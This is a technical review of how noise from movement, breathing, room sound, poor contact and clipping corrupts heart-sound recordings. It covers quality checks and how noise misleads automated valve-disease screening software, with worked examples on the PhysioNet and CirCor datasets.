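# Checking heart-sound recordings for noise before automated cardiac screening

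## Heart sounds, recording devices and automated screening

A phonocardiogram (PCG) is a recording of the heart's sounds as a waveform over time. Doctors have listened to these sounds through a stethoscope since René Laennec made the first one, out of wood, in 1816. This practice, called auscultation, remains a cheap first test for a narrowed or leaking heart valve. According to PhysioNet (2016), attempts to automate it began more than fifty years ago with a simple program meant to find children with rheumatic heart disease. In a modern system, a sensor on the chest records for several seconds and software labels the recording normal or abnormal. A person with an abnormal result then has an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination that determines whether a valve is diseased. The software needs a recording in which the heart is audible. Movement, a noisy room or a badly placed sensor can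 spoil the recording, and the software may still label it. A quality check accepts or rejects the recording before anyone uses that label.

The case for screening is that much valve disease goes unnoticed. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, cite the PREVUE-VALVE study, which examined people aged 65 to 85 in pharmacies and found moderate or severe valve disease in 8.2% of them, almost twice the earlier estimates. Theriault-Lauzier, Suc and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, estimate that half of all older adults in the community have unrecognised valve disease, which is consistent with the 8.2% figure only if most of it is mild. They report that general practitioners using ordinary auscultation detect 44% of significant valve disease and 32% of mild disease, and correctly clear 69% of people without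 significant disease. Estimates of sensitivity vary widely, from 16% to 91% in a systematic review that Abbaoui and colleagues cite. Echocardiography is far better, but it needs a trained operator and a cardiologist to read the result.

### The heart cycle and its sounds

An adult heart at rest beats about once every 0.8 seconds. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Computer-Aided Heart Sound Detection Techniques*, divide that into roughly 0.35 seconds of systole, when the heart contracts and pumps out blood, and 0.45 seconds of diastole, when it relaxes and refills. The first heart sound (S1, the "lub") comes when the mitral and tricuspid valves close at the start of systole, and the second (S2, the "dub") comes when the aortic and pulmonary valves close at the end of it.

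Published durations for the two sounds differ. Liu, Springer and Clifford (2017), in *Performance of an open-source heart sound segmentation algorithm on eight independent databases*, use averages of 122 milliseconds for S1 and 92 for S2, while Li and colleagues list 50–100 and 25–50. Both give S2 as the shorter sound. Children's hearts beat faster, so the sounds are closer together. At 102 beats a minute, the average in a large Brazilian collection made up mostly of children, a whole cycle takes under 0.6 seconds.

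S1 and S2 are low sounds, with most of their energy between 20 and 150 hertz (Hz, or vibrations per second), according to *From Fixed-Frequency to Tunable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The strongest component can lie near the bottom of that range. *Fabrication of Stretchable Piezoelectric Sensor with a Kirigami Design* reports that it averaged 30 Hz for S1 and about 39 Hz for S2 over five consecutive beats recorded with a stretchable chest sensor.

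A murmur is a longer sound, made by turbulent blood flow, that fills part or all of the gap between S1 and S2, or between S2 and the next S1. Wang and colleagues report that murmurs are commonly at 300–600 Hz. Torabi, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *MEMS and ECM Sensor Technologies for Cardiorespiratory Sound Monitoring*, report that they mostly occupy lower frequencies but can reach 600 Hz. When choosing a filter, it is safest to assume that a murmur may overlap S1 and S2 in frequency or be well above them.

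Much of the diagnosis of a murmur depends on when it occurs and where it is loudest. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* (Oliveira, Renna and colleagues, 2022) describes the common patterns. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed aortic valve, causes a harsh systolic murmur that swells and fades and is loudest at the upper right edge of the breastbone. Mitral regurgitation, a leak in the mitral valve, causes a systolic murmur that is loudest at the apex, the lower left point of the heart. Mitral stenosis and aortic regurgitation cause diastolic murmurs, which are fainter and harder to detect. Many murmurs are innocent, meaning they don't indicate disease. These are very common in infants and usually occur early in systole. Because each valve is easiest to hear at a different spot, examiners listen at four standard positions on the chest (aortic, pulmonary, tricuspid and mitral), and a recording from one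 position can miss a murmur that is clear at another.

### Three kinds of device

A digital stethoscope works like an ordinary one, except that a sensor turns the vibration into an electrical signal, which the device amplifies and stores. A doctor, nurse or trained technician, who knows where the four positions are, holds it in a clinic or at a screening session. Oliveira and colleagues point out that each stethoscope strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, so the same murmur can seem higher or lower in pitch depending on the instrument.

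A phone can record heart sounds through its own microphone or through an attached chest piece or external microphone. The built-in microphone is designed for speech, and the person using it is often the phone's owner, at home, with nobody to correct the phone's position on the chest. A phone with an attachment suits a health worker visiting villages or homes. Public datasets included phone recordings early on. One half of the Pascal challenge database came from a smartphone app, and that half has a separate class for artefacts, alongside normal sounds, murmurs and extra heart sounds.

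A patch, tape or strap holds a wearable sensor on the chest while the wearer sits, sleeps or walks. The evidence for these sensors still comes mostly from small demonstrations. Torabi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fixed small microphones to three healthy women with surgical tape and an elastic band, and *Broadband wearable acoustic sensing for continuous cardiopulmonary monitoring* shows S1 and S2 clearly in a 1.5-second stretch from one man. These results show that the sensors can pick up heart sounds, but give little evidence of how well they work over a day's wear, when no operator waits for a quiet moment to record. However, a device that records for hours can discard most of the recording and still have enough to use.

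### From recording to referral

Most systems pass the sound through much the same sequence:

recording → filtering → rescaling → segmentation (optional) → time-frequency picture → classifier → refer or do not refer

Filtering keeps one band of frequencies and weakens the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Heart Sound Analysis in the Deep Learning Era*, by Ren, Chang and colleagues, lists published filters ranging from 25–250 Hz to 50–950 Hz, including 25–400 Hz. The narrowest removes most of the band where Wang and colleagues place murmurs, and the widest weakens the lowest frequencies of S1. Filters cannot separate sounds that share a frequency, and normal breathing occupies 100–500 Hz. Some systems also look for sudden spikes, such as those from the sensor rubbing on skin, and replace them with zeros.

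Rescaling every recording to a common range, often −1 to 1, makes faint heart sounds from under a thick chest wall comparable with loud ones from a thin child. It also hides how faint the original was, so a recording of almost nothing but the device's own hiss comes out at full volume. If a recording contains a single loud knock, the knock takes up the whole range and the heartbeats shrink towards zero.

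Segmentation divides the sound into heartbeats and their four phases: S1, systole, S2 and diastole. A widely used method is a hidden semi-Markov model, a statistical model that uses the phases' fixed order, usual lengths and typical loudness patterns to find the sequence that best fits the recording. Liu and colleagues tested an open-source version on 102,306 beats. Its F1 score, which falls when the software misses a phase or marks a false one, was 98.5% for S1 and systole and 97.2% for S2 and diastole. These scores are high, but they apply only to recordings that had already passed a human quality check. Before the test, the researchers had excluded 399 of the 4,021 recordings because noise made them impossible to segment by hand. The algorithm would still have marked a sequence of S1s and S2s in any of those 399, because its rules allow no other output.

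The software then turns the sound into an image called a spectrogram. It cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, measures the power at each frequency in each slice, and plots the results with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. S1 and S2 appear as brief marks near the bottom, and a murmur appears as a smear between them. A classifier, commonly a neural network of the kind used to sort photographs, turns the image into a score. If the score is above a threshold that the developers choose, the software recommends referral.

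A quality check can be made at several points in the screening process. Immediately after recording, it can prompt a second attempt while the person is still there, and it can use the raw sound before filtering and rescaling remove some of the signs of noise. After segmentation, it can also use the regularity of the beats. After classification, it can use the classifier's uncertainty, though the person may have gone home by then. At any of these points, the check adds a third outcome to "refer" and "do not refer". The rules of the 2016 PhysioNet competition included this outcome by letting software answer "unsure", meaning that the recording was too noisy and should be taken again.

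### Measuring noise and measuring accuracy

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared waveform. Engineers state it in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the heart sounds and the noise have equal power. At 14 dB the heart sounds have about 25 times the power of the noise, because 10 raised to the power 1.4 is about 25. A negative value means the noise is stronger. Researchers know the SNR exactly only when they have added the noise themselves. In a recording made at home, the heart sounds and background noise are already mixed, so software has to estimate the SNR. S1 and S2 are usually the loudest parts of the heartbeat and dominate the SNR, so a recording can have a good SNR even when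 noise completely covers a faint murmur.

Suppose ten people record their hearts and echocardiography finds valve disease in four. The classifier gives those four people scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six healthy people get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags three of the four diseased people, a sensitivity of 75%, and clears five of the six healthy ones, a specificity of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth patient but also refers one more healthy person.

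The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy person in which the diseased person has the higher score. Here that is 21 of 24 pairs, or 0.875. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

In real screening, fewer than four in ten people have disease. Among 1,000 people with PREVUE-VALVE's 8.2% rate of disease, general practitioners with the accuracy given above would find 36 of the 82 people with disease and also flag 285 of the 918 without it. Roughly eight in nine referrals would therefore turn up nothing significant. Software that flags even slightly too many people without disease can fill an echocardiography clinic in the same way.

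These counts exclude anyone whose recording the check rejects. Developers can therefore raise sensitivity, specificity and AUROC together just by rejecting difficult recordings, so studies should also report coverage, the share of people who get a result.

### Two public collections

Much of the research on noisy heart sounds uses the same two sets of recordings, both from PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals.

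The first is the PhysioNet 2016 collection. *Classification of Normal/Abnormal Heart Sound Recordings* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues) describes 4,430 recordings from 1,072 people, with 3,153 in the training set and 1,277 in a hidden test set. Seven research groups gathered them over more than a decade, using different equipment in clinics and homes. In *An open access database for the evaluation of heart sound algorithms*, Liu, Springer and colleagues (2016) instead count 2,435 recordings from 1,297 people. The public portion that most later work uses has 3,240 recordings, the number given in *Non-invasive ML methods for diagnosis of congenital heart disease*.

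"Abnormal" in this collection generally means that the recording came from a patient, typically with a valve defect or coronary artery disease, whether or not anything abnormal is audible. The proportion of abnormal recordings also differs between sources, at 7% of the 2,054 training recordings from one and 68% of the 409 from another, so software can score well partly by recognising the equipment or the room. When Clifford and colleagues trained their simple example program on all but one source and tested it on the remaining one, its average score (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.59, compared with 0.71 when the sources were mixed. It did worst, at 0.47, on the training source with the largest share of noisy recordings, though those recordings were also unusually short, at about eight seconds.

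The second collection, CirCor DigiScope, supplied the data for PhysioNet's 2022 competition. Oliveira and colleagues gathered its 5,282 recordings from 1,568 people at two screening campaigns in the Brazilian state of Paraíba, in 2014 and 2015. One operator made every recording with the same model of digital stethoscope, a Littmann 3200, mostly at the four standard positions. The collection therefore avoids the mix of equipment in the 2016 data, but it still contains noise from a working clinic, including rubbing from the stethoscope and children crying or laughing. Specialists also judged the quality of the recordings.

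A specialist found murmurs in 305 of the participants and described each by timing, shape, pitch and loudness. The labels are based only on what was audible, so software trained on them learns to find murmurs, and a diseased valve that makes no murmur counts as normal. The participants' ages also limit the data's usefulness for valve screening, since about 63% were children and another 20% were infants. The people who would benefit most from this screening are mainly over 65, with slower hearts and very different chests.

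## How movement, surrounding noise and poor contact corrupt a recording

A sensor on the chest responds to every vibration that reaches it, whatever made it. Unwanted vibrations arrive through the air and through the body, or start where the sensor touches the skin. The contact also determines how much of the heart sound gets through, and the electronics can distort whatever arrives. One expression covers all of these effects:

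$$x(t) = D\big[(k * h)(t) + n(t)\big]$$

A heart-sound recording contains the sound of the heart, unwanted sound, and distortion added by the device. Tissue, clothing and the sensor's contact with the body also weaken some frequencies of the heart sound more than others. A filter can reduce unwanted sound at frequencies where the heart is quiet, but it cannot recover a murmur that poor contact has pushed below the noise or undo the device's distortion.

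The ranges in this table are approximate, and they vary with the person and the device.

| Source | In the waveform | Main frequencies | How long it lasts | Can a filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor rubbing or sliding | Sharp, irregular spikes | Very wide | A fraction of a second per slip | Only the part outside the heart's band |
| Hand tremor | Slow sway beneath the beats | About 10 Hz | As long as the hand holds the sensor | Mostly |
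| Muscle tension | Low, uneven rumble | Mostly below 50 Hz | As long as the muscle works | Partly |
| Walking | A large thump at each step | Mostly low | The whole walk | Partly |
| Breathing | A hiss that swells and fades | 25–1,500 Hz | Every breath | Only the upper part |
| Coughing | One large burst | Very wide | Under a second | No, but software can cut it out |
| Digestion | Irregular gurgles | Overlap with murmurs | Usually short | Partly |
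| Speech | Bursts that follow the syllables | From about 85 Hz to several thousand | Seconds or more | Only the upper part |
| Appliances | Steady hum or hiss | Hum at 50 or 60 Hz and multiples; hiss much wider | Minutes | Partly |
| Weak contact | Faint beats, sometimes crackles | Crackles at 250–1,950 Hz | As long as the contact is poor | Some crackles; lost heart sound never returns |
| Clipping | Flat-topped peaks | New frequencies above the original sound | Each loud peak | No |

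### Rubbing, shaking and walking

*A Low-Noise-Level Heart Sound System Based on Novel Thorax-Integration Head Design*, which presents a stick-on alternative to the hand-held stethoscope, explains that pressing a stethoscope to the chest by hand gives unstable contact. The diaphragm, the thin disc that touches the patient, makes a noise whenever it shifts against the chest, the clothes or the operator's fingers. Because this noise starts at the sensor, it can easily be louder than a heart sound that has crossed the chest wall. On a spectrogram it appears as a vertical stripe through all frequencies. A person can spot the stripe at once, but a filter removes only its highest and lowest frequencies, and the rest still overlaps S1, S2 or the gap between them.

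Hands shake around ten times a second, below most of the energy in S1, so a filter that cuts frequencies below 20 or 25 Hz removes most of the tremor. Tense muscles also rumble at somewhat higher frequencies, where S1 and S2 are strongest. This rumble can come from the operator or from a patient who is shivering or propped on one elbow.

Walking jolts the whole body at each step, and a sensor with any weight lags behind the skin. People also commonly take 100 to 120 steps a minute, which is close to the heart rate of 102–106 beats a minute in the walking test in *Broadband wearable acoustic sensing for continuous cardiopulmonary monitoring*. Software that looks for a regular thump could therefore mistake footsteps for heartbeats.

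### Breathing, coughing and digestion

The lungs partly cover the heart, so breathing sounds reach the sensor by much the same route as the heartbeat. Lung sounds range from about 25 to 1,500 Hz, according to *Use of Wavelet Transform to Detect Compensated and Decompensated Stages*, so they overlap almost all of the heart's frequency range. For newborn recordings, *Noisy Neonatal Chest Sound Separation for High-Quality Heart and Lung Sounds* (2022) treats heart and lung sounds as noise for each other, in addition to crying, talking and stethoscope movement.

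Breathing noise can also be mistaken for a sign of disease. *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks* (2019) includes a normal recording in which a breath has the shape of a diastolic murmur. A few more beats usually make the difference clear, because a murmur recurs at the same point in each cardiac cycle, while breathing noise shifts relative to the heartbeat. A recording of two or three heartbeats may be too short to show this.

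A cough makes a loud sound and jolts the chest wall, and the best fix is to cut the affected beats from the recording. Digestive sounds are quieter and more irregular, and they are likely to interfere most at the mitral position, which is close to the stomach.

Recordings from a training manikin lack the noise that a patient's breathing, muscles and movement add. *AI-Driven Cardiorespiratory Signal Processing* (2026) used a manikin in a quiet room, with the stethoscope held steady, to avoid such noise. These recordings are useful for developing methods of separating heart from lung sounds, but testing a quality check on them does not show whether it works on living patients.

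### Speech, appliances and clinic noise

Room noise gets into a stethoscope by shaking its sensor. The sensor in a traditional stethoscope head is light and sits in a hollow space, so even weak sound from the room can move it. The patient's voice also travels through the chest wall, so even a sensor that doesn't respond to airborne sound will pick it up.

Shariat Panah, Hines and McKeever (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Noise and Degradations on Heart Sound Classification Models*, mixed clean heart sounds with 21 kinds of noise, including a kettle, a vacuum cleaner, a television, a barking dog and a closing door. They labelled most household noises long and a few, such as the door and the dog, short. In their earlier survey, thirteen clinicians listened to 20 contaminated recordings and found ambient noise more disruptive than movement or body noise, and long noises worse than short ones.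 The panel was small, but it makes sense that long noises are worse, because a slammed door spoils one beat while a dishwasher covers every beat.

Hospitals are noisy too. In a study of 296 inpatients, *Smartphone for heart sound measurement in hospital* (2025), assessors rated 86% of all phone recordings good, but only 67% of those from the emergency room. The noises they found included conversation and medical devices. The emergency room's lower figure may be partly due to its patients, who are often breathless or restless.

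Many digital stethoscopes try to cancel room noise, and one way is to subtract the signal from a second microphone that faces outwards. This works only if both microphones receive the same noise. In *Development of an Electronic Stethoscope and a Classification Algorithm for Cardiopulmonary Sounds*, subtraction cut the noise to between a quarter and a sixth of its original level on the bench, but did much worse on the skin of a volunteer's lower leg. There, the noise peaked at 300 Hz inside the stethoscope and at 350 or 375 Hz at the outer microphone, because the sound had passed through different materials.

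### Why a band-pass filter leaves so much behind

A band-pass filter acts only on frequency, so it treats 150 Hz from a murmur exactly as it treats 150 Hz from a breath.

Suppose breathing noise is spread evenly over 100–500 Hz, the range given earlier for normal breathing. A 25–400 Hz filter removes a quarter of it, which improves the SNR by 10 log₁₀(4/3), or about 1.2 dB, too little to help much. Cutting everything above 100 Hz would remove all the breathing noise and leave S1 and S2 clear, but it would also remove most murmurs. In *Detection of severe aortic stenosis using smartphone microphones*, which compared 38 patients with 24 controls, phone and stethoscope recordings both showed the murmur at 100–600 Hz.

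Speech is also hard to filter out. The pitch of an adult voice is usually between 85 and 255 Hz, so a filter wide enough for murmurs passes the pitch and its first overtones and removes mainly the consonants, leaving the voice muffled but still present. Friction noise covers all frequencies, so some of it passes through any filter. A very narrow filter can remove mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, but it also removes part of S1 and S2, which are strongest around the same frequencies.

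Averaging many heartbeats separates heart sounds from noise by timing instead of frequency. If software lines up N beats and averages them, noise unrelated to the heartbeat partly cancels, and the SNR improves by 10 log₁₀ N dB, or 12 dB for 16 beats. *Precision wearable accelerometer contact microphones for longitudinal monitoring of mechano-acoustic cardiopulmonary signals* recommends long recordings and averaging to separate heart vibrations from body movement. However, turbulent blood flow makes a murmur's waveform vary from beat to beat, so averaging the waveforms cancels the murmur along with the noise. Averaging the loudness at each moment keeps the murmur, but it also keeps steady noise.

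### Weak contact, clothing and the wrong spot

Poor contact weakens the recorded heart sound and can also add noise. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Regularity and mechanism of fake crackle noise in an electronic stethoscope*, recorded the lungs of 56 healthy young adults in a quiet room with a Littmann 3200, the model that Oliveira and colleagues used for the CirCor collection. They heard crackles like those of lung disease in 61 of 500 recordings, and in 56 of those the crackles occurred only as the person breathed in. They could reproduce the sound by letting the diaphragm lift slightly off the skin while still partly touching it. The chest expands with each breath and loosens the contact, most of all over the lower lungs. The same mechanism could affect recordings made at heart positions, where the crackles would overlap much of the frequency range of murmurs.

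Pressing harder to improve contact also changes the recorded sound. *Diaphragm Design for an Electret Microphone Stethoscope* reviews experiments by Nowak and Nowak, who varied the force on a stethoscope and concluded that the sound changed mainly because the tissue underneath changed shape. Two operators who press with different force can therefore record different spectra from the same person. Clothing between the skin and the sensor weakens the sound and adds noise when it rubs.

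Bad placement is harder to detect than any of these problems because the recording may be clean. In healthy wearers of the broadband chest sensor described above, S2 was more than 0.7 times as tall as S1 at the aortic and pulmonary positions, and less than half as tall at the tricuspid and mitral positions. A recording labelled "aortic" but made near the apex will therefore look fine but have the wrong ratio of S2 to S1, and it may miss a murmur altogether. Zhang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *LubDubDecoder*, held a phone at nine places on the torso and used its motion sensor to record the heart's vibrations rather than its sounds, though both cross the same tissue. The average correlation between the waveforms was 0.37, where 1 would mean identical shapes, and at one place on the lower abdomen they could not identify any heart events.

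### Clipping and the phone's own processing

A digital recorder can only store values up to a fixed maximum. When a sound exceeds it, the recorder stores the maximum until the sound drops, which flattens the tops of the peaks. This distortion, called clipping, removes part of the signal and adds frequencies that the heart never produced. For example, clipping a 50 Hz tone evenly at top and bottom adds components at 150 and 250 Hz, inside the murmur band. A filter may round off the corners but cannot restore the peaks.

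The usual cause of clipping is too much amplification. Users of Echoes, the public app from *Smartphone as an electronic stethoscope* (Luo, Lamata and colleagues, 2022), adjust the microphone's amplification themselves. They may turn it up to capture a faint heartbeat, and a knock to the phone can then clip the recording. Clipping is easy to detect in the raw file because many neighbouring samples share the same extreme value, but it is much harder to detect after rescaling or filtering.

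Phones also process sound to make speech clearer. Automatic gain control turns the volume down after a loud sound and up again in a quiet passage, so it can lower S1 and raise the background between S1 and S2, where a systolic murmur would be. Noise suppression reduces steady sounds that don't resemble speech, which can include a long murmur. Saving the file in a lossy format discards detail that a listener is unlikely to miss but a classifier might. These changes don't look like noise, so a noise check may not detect them. Many phones let an app request audio with little or no processing, and a developer should use that option and record which phones lack it.

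### What three phones could record

In *Cardiac Auscultation Using Smartphones*, Kang, Joe and colleagues (2018) report the clearest early test of phones without attachments, done at a Korean hospital. They recruited 46 adults (median age 65.5) who had had an echocardiogram in the previous six months. Twenty had a systolic murmur, five a diastolic murmur, one a fourth heart sound and 20 normal sounds. Researchers who knew how to listen to a heart placed the microphone edge of a Samsung Galaxy S5, a Galaxy S6 and an LG G3 on each person's bare chest. In a quiet room, they chose the best of the four standard positions, waited until the screen showed a stable heartbeat, and recorded for about ten seconds. Cardiologists made reference recordings with a Littmann 3200.

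Only 30 of the 46 people (65%) had interpretable recordings after noise reduction. The others failed because of faint heart sounds, background noise or poor cooperation from the patient. A neural network then correctly classified 87–90% of the 30, depending on the phone. At best, that is 27 correct results among all 46 people, or 59%.

In the pilot, recordings were interpretable for 15 of the 20 people with systolic murmurs and 14 of the 20 with normal sounds, but for none of the five with diastolic murmurs. They were also uninterpretable for all five people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Mitral stenosis, one cause of diastolic murmurs, often leads to atrial fibrillation, so the two groups may largely overlap. The pilot was too small to separate the effects of diastolic murmurs and atrial fibrillation.

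Kang and colleagues considered breathing less of a problem than they had expected, because they put heart sounds at 20–100 Hz and lung sounds at 100–2,500 Hz, and a simple band-pass filter separated them. That is reasonable for S1 and S2 but not for murmurs above 100 Hz, which are the reason for screening. Recording conditions were also easier than in ordinary use, because the phones were expensive models, trained people held them, and the researchers selected the patients instead of taking everyone who came.

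### Stethoscopes and wearables

The head of a digital stethoscope is built to seal against the chest, so it lets in less room noise than a phone does, and the main problem is the hand holding it. The bell mode of one Thinklabs model passes 20–650 Hz and the diaphragm mode 20–2,000 Hz, so the operator's choice of mode filters the sound before any software processes it. *Sound differences between electronic and acoustic stethoscopes* found differences in frequency response between models, and marked differences between modes of the same model. A threshold for "too much high-frequency noise" that suits one instrument may be wrong for another.

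Wearable sensors avoid the noise made by a hand holding the device, but they record the wearer's movements during daily life. A contact sensor that responds only to vibration in the surface beneath it won't pick up a television, but it will pick up body movement. In *A Multi-Domain Feature Framework for Bone-conducted Phonocardiogram Signal Quality Assessment*, Wu, Li and colleagues studied a sensor that detects heart sounds conducted through bone. It resists room noise, but movement and muscle tremor contaminate its recordings. In the worst of their five-second segments, noise dominates or no repeating beat is recognisable. They filter the sound to 20–80 Hz before judging its quality, which suits a device for timing heartbeats but removes most of the sound of a murmur.

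Earphones can pick up the heart because sealing the ear canal amplifies low-frequency sounds from inside the body, but the seal also amplifies sounds from the jaw and neck. Zhang and colleagues found that chewing, nodding, talking and walking all produced low-frequency signals that were often larger than the heartbeat and that filtering only partly removed. They discard any ten-second stretch that contains movement. Music interfered much less, because their system reconstructs vibrations below 50 Hz and most of the energy in music lies above that. The movement recordings came from one member of the research team, so they show what kind of contamination to expect but not how often it occurs.

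When researchers wore rigid and flexible versions of the broadband chest sensor at the same time, the flexible one still recorded clear S1 and S2 peaks during a walk, while friction and movement swamped the rigid one's signal. Clear peaks are enough for measuring heart rate, but the test did not include murmurs, which are much fainter.

### What the person recording can do

Placement comes first because no later step can correct it. Kang and colleagues found that the phone had to be on bare skin and in the right spot. The Echoes app tells users to take off the phone's case, choose one of four positions and put the phone directly on the skin. Training seems to help a little. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Pediatric Smartphone Lung Auscultation by Parents*, doctors and then parents recorded the lungs of 46 children by phone, and 85% of the doctors' recordings were of good quality, compared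 with 77% of the parents'. The parents were in a clinic and had just watched a doctor do it, so the gap at home could be wider.

The position where a heart sound is easiest to hear is sometimes more prone to disturbance from movement. In *Diagnostic performance of wearable acoustic–electrocardiographic indices for screening secundum atrial septal defect*, children wore a chest patch at the mitral position, where movement disturbed it less, although the S2 feature of interest is easiest to hear at the pulmonary position. The same trained cardiologist placed every patch to within 3 millimetres, which few screening programmes could match.

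To limit movement, people are usually advised to lie down, support the arm that holds the sensor, stop talking and pause their breathing. In *A Low-Cost, Portable, High-Throughput Wireless Sensor System for Phonocardiography Applications*, volunteers lay on their backs and held their breath for the whole ten seconds. Users of the Echoes app only have to breathe out, which is more realistic for someone with heart failure. Neither study compared its method with ordinary breathing, so the support for these methods is mostly physical reasoning and long clinical habit. Doctors also have patients lean forward to bring out the murmur of aortic regurgitation, and roll onto the left side for mitral stenosis. Phone studies should test both positions, because the Korean pilot lost five diastolic murmurs.

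Some noises take more effort to get rid of than others. An operator can wait for a dog to stop barking but has to switch off a dishwasher. Clinicians found steady noises, like the dishwasher's, worse.

In a survey by Shariat Panah and colleagues, 92% of clinicians said that a diagnosable recording needs at least six heartbeats. At 75 beats a minute, six beats take just under five seconds, but often not all of them are clean. In *Passive Smartphone-Microphone Phonocardiography for Joint Maternal-Fetal Cardiac Well-Being Monitoring*, Rahman (2026) analysed 28 recordings that a pregnant woman made by holding or taping a phone to her lower abdomen, with no instructions about noise, pressure or length. Possible heart sound filled between 3% and 50% of each recording, and about 20% on average. The rest was silence, handling noise or faint background. The average recording lasted 48 seconds, and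 20% of that is less than ten seconds. A chest recording should do better, because the abdomen is a poor place to hear the mother's heart. Rahman also had no reference measurement to confirm which sounds were heartbeats. Still, a ten-second recording leaves a beginner little to spare, and recording for thirty seconds takes almost no extra effort.

Trying again helps up to a point. Among 1,148 users of the Echoes app, about 60% made a good recording on the first attempt, about 75% had made at least one within three, and the figure levelled off near 80%. The count is cumulative, so it would rise even without the learning that Luo and colleagues inferred from it. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, 94% of users would have succeeded by the third. The much lower real figure suggests that some people fail repeatedly for a lasting reason, such as their build, their phone or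 a misunderstanding about where to put it. Among the few users with a body mass index above 30, the success rate was 56% after one attempt and still 56% after three. For them, a different position or device is more likely to help than a prompt to try again.

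## What noise does to automated detection

Screening software can miss valve disease when noise covers a murmur, and can refer a healthy person when noise resembles one. Noise can also disrupt earlier steps, such as finding the heartbeats or rescaling the sound. The classifier then receives a distorted signal, even if a doctor could have heard the heart well enough in the original recording.

### Covering a murmur

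Most classifiers work on the energy in each frequency band at each moment. Azam, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Heart Sound Classification Considering Additive Noise and Convolutional Distortion*, worked out what noise does to that quantity. The heart sound and the noise are unrelated, so on average their energies add, and the sensor's response multiplies the sum:

$$|X_i|^2 = \left(|S_i|^2 + |N_i|^2\right)|H_i|^2$$

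Here X is the recorded sound in band i, S the heart sound, N the noise and H the sensor's response. Software usually takes the logarithm:

$$\log|X_i|^2 = \log|H_i|^2 + \log\left(|S_i|^2 + |N_i|^2\right)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the sensor's effect into a separate constant, which software can remove by subtracting each band's average. The noise stays inside the same logarithm as the heart sound, so subtraction can't separate them.

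Suppose a murmur has an energy of 1 in some band during systole, and the device's own hiss has an energy of 0.01. On a spectrogram, that band is about 20 dB stronger in a patient with the murmur than in a healthy person. Steady noise with an energy of 10 raises the totals to 11.01 for the patient and 10.01 for the healthy person, a difference of only 0.4 dB. Random noise varies by more than that from one slice of sound to the next, so only an average over many beats could reveal the murmur. Yet if S1 and S2 bring the recording's average power to 100 times that of the murmur, the recording's SNR is still 10 dB.

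Noise interferes much less with measuring heart rate than with detecting murmurs, because software needs only the loudest part of each beat to measure heart rate. *Instant Preliminary Cardiac Analysis from Smartphone Auscultation* (2026) describes an app that reliably estimated dogs' heart rates from phone recordings made in widely varying conditions. The app's murmur detector had done very well on PhysioNet's competition data, but the developers could not properly evaluate it on the dog recordings because the result depended too much on signal quality, microphone placement and background noise.

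### Resembling a murmur

The murmur of a leaking aortic valve starts loud after S2 and fades. A breath that fades over the same interval, like the one in *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks*, has the same loudness pattern. According to the paper, low-pitched wheezes and bronchial breathing, a harsh sound often heard over diseased lung, can confuse even trained cardiologists. False alarms may therefore be more common in people with lung disease. A quality check can also mistake a loud murmur for noise.

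The effect of one such noise depends on how the software combines its results. Nogueira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of Heart Sound Segments for Synchronous Classification of Multi-channel Heart Sounds*, cut recordings into three-second segments, about 23 per recording. One of their comparison methods classified a person as abnormal if any segment was classified as abnormal. If each segment of a healthy recording had a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, this rule would misclassify 37% of healthy people. The segments overlap, so real errors would cluster and the figure would be somewhat lower. Four classifiers using this rule reached sensitivities of 93–99% but specificities of only 43–72%.

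### Losing track of the beats

Yuenyong, Nishihara and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for automatic heart sound analysis without segmentation*, show how a single extra peak can disrupt a simple segmentation method. The software traces the loudness of the recording, marks each peak above a threshold, and compares the two gaps between three neighbouring peaks. Systole is normally shorter than diastole, so the software takes the shorter gap as systole, labels the peaks on either side S1 and S2, and alternates the labels through the rest of the recording.

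Suppose the software labels the heart sounds correctly until a knock falls in one diastole. It labels the knock S1 and the next real S1 as S2, and every later label is also swapped. A systolic murmur after the knock would then appear diastolic, which points to a different valve problem.

Software can guard against mistaking a knock for a heart sound by deleting the smaller of any two peaks that are too close together, but if the knock is louder, it deletes the heart sound instead. At fast heart rates, diastole shortens until it is about as long as systole, so software can't tell them apart by the length of the gaps between sounds. The hidden semi-Markov model avoids some of these errors by fitting the whole sequence at once.

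Yuenyong and colleagues classified recordings without labelling the sounds. They compared the loudness curve with a delayed copy of itself and took the delay that gave the best match as the length of one beat. They then passed five beats to the classifier, so that a knock in one beat had little effect on the total. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.92 without added noise and 0.90 with either white noise at an SNR of 10 dB or bursts of up to 0.3 seconds. The method assumes a steady heart rate, so it is unsuitable for patients with atrial fibrillation.

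### How one knock changes the whole recording

Suppose a knock has ten times the amplitude of S1 and the software rescales the recording by dividing it by its largest value. The knock becomes 1, S1 becomes 0.1, and a murmur with one-tenth the amplitude of S1 becomes 0.01. Every heart sound is then 20 dB lower than in a clean recording rescaled the same way.

The recording still contains the murmur, and a developer could restore the heart sounds by cutting out the knock and rescaling again. The harm arises because the classifier learned from recordings in which S1 nearly filled the range, and the heart sounds in this recording are as faint as the background in those examples.

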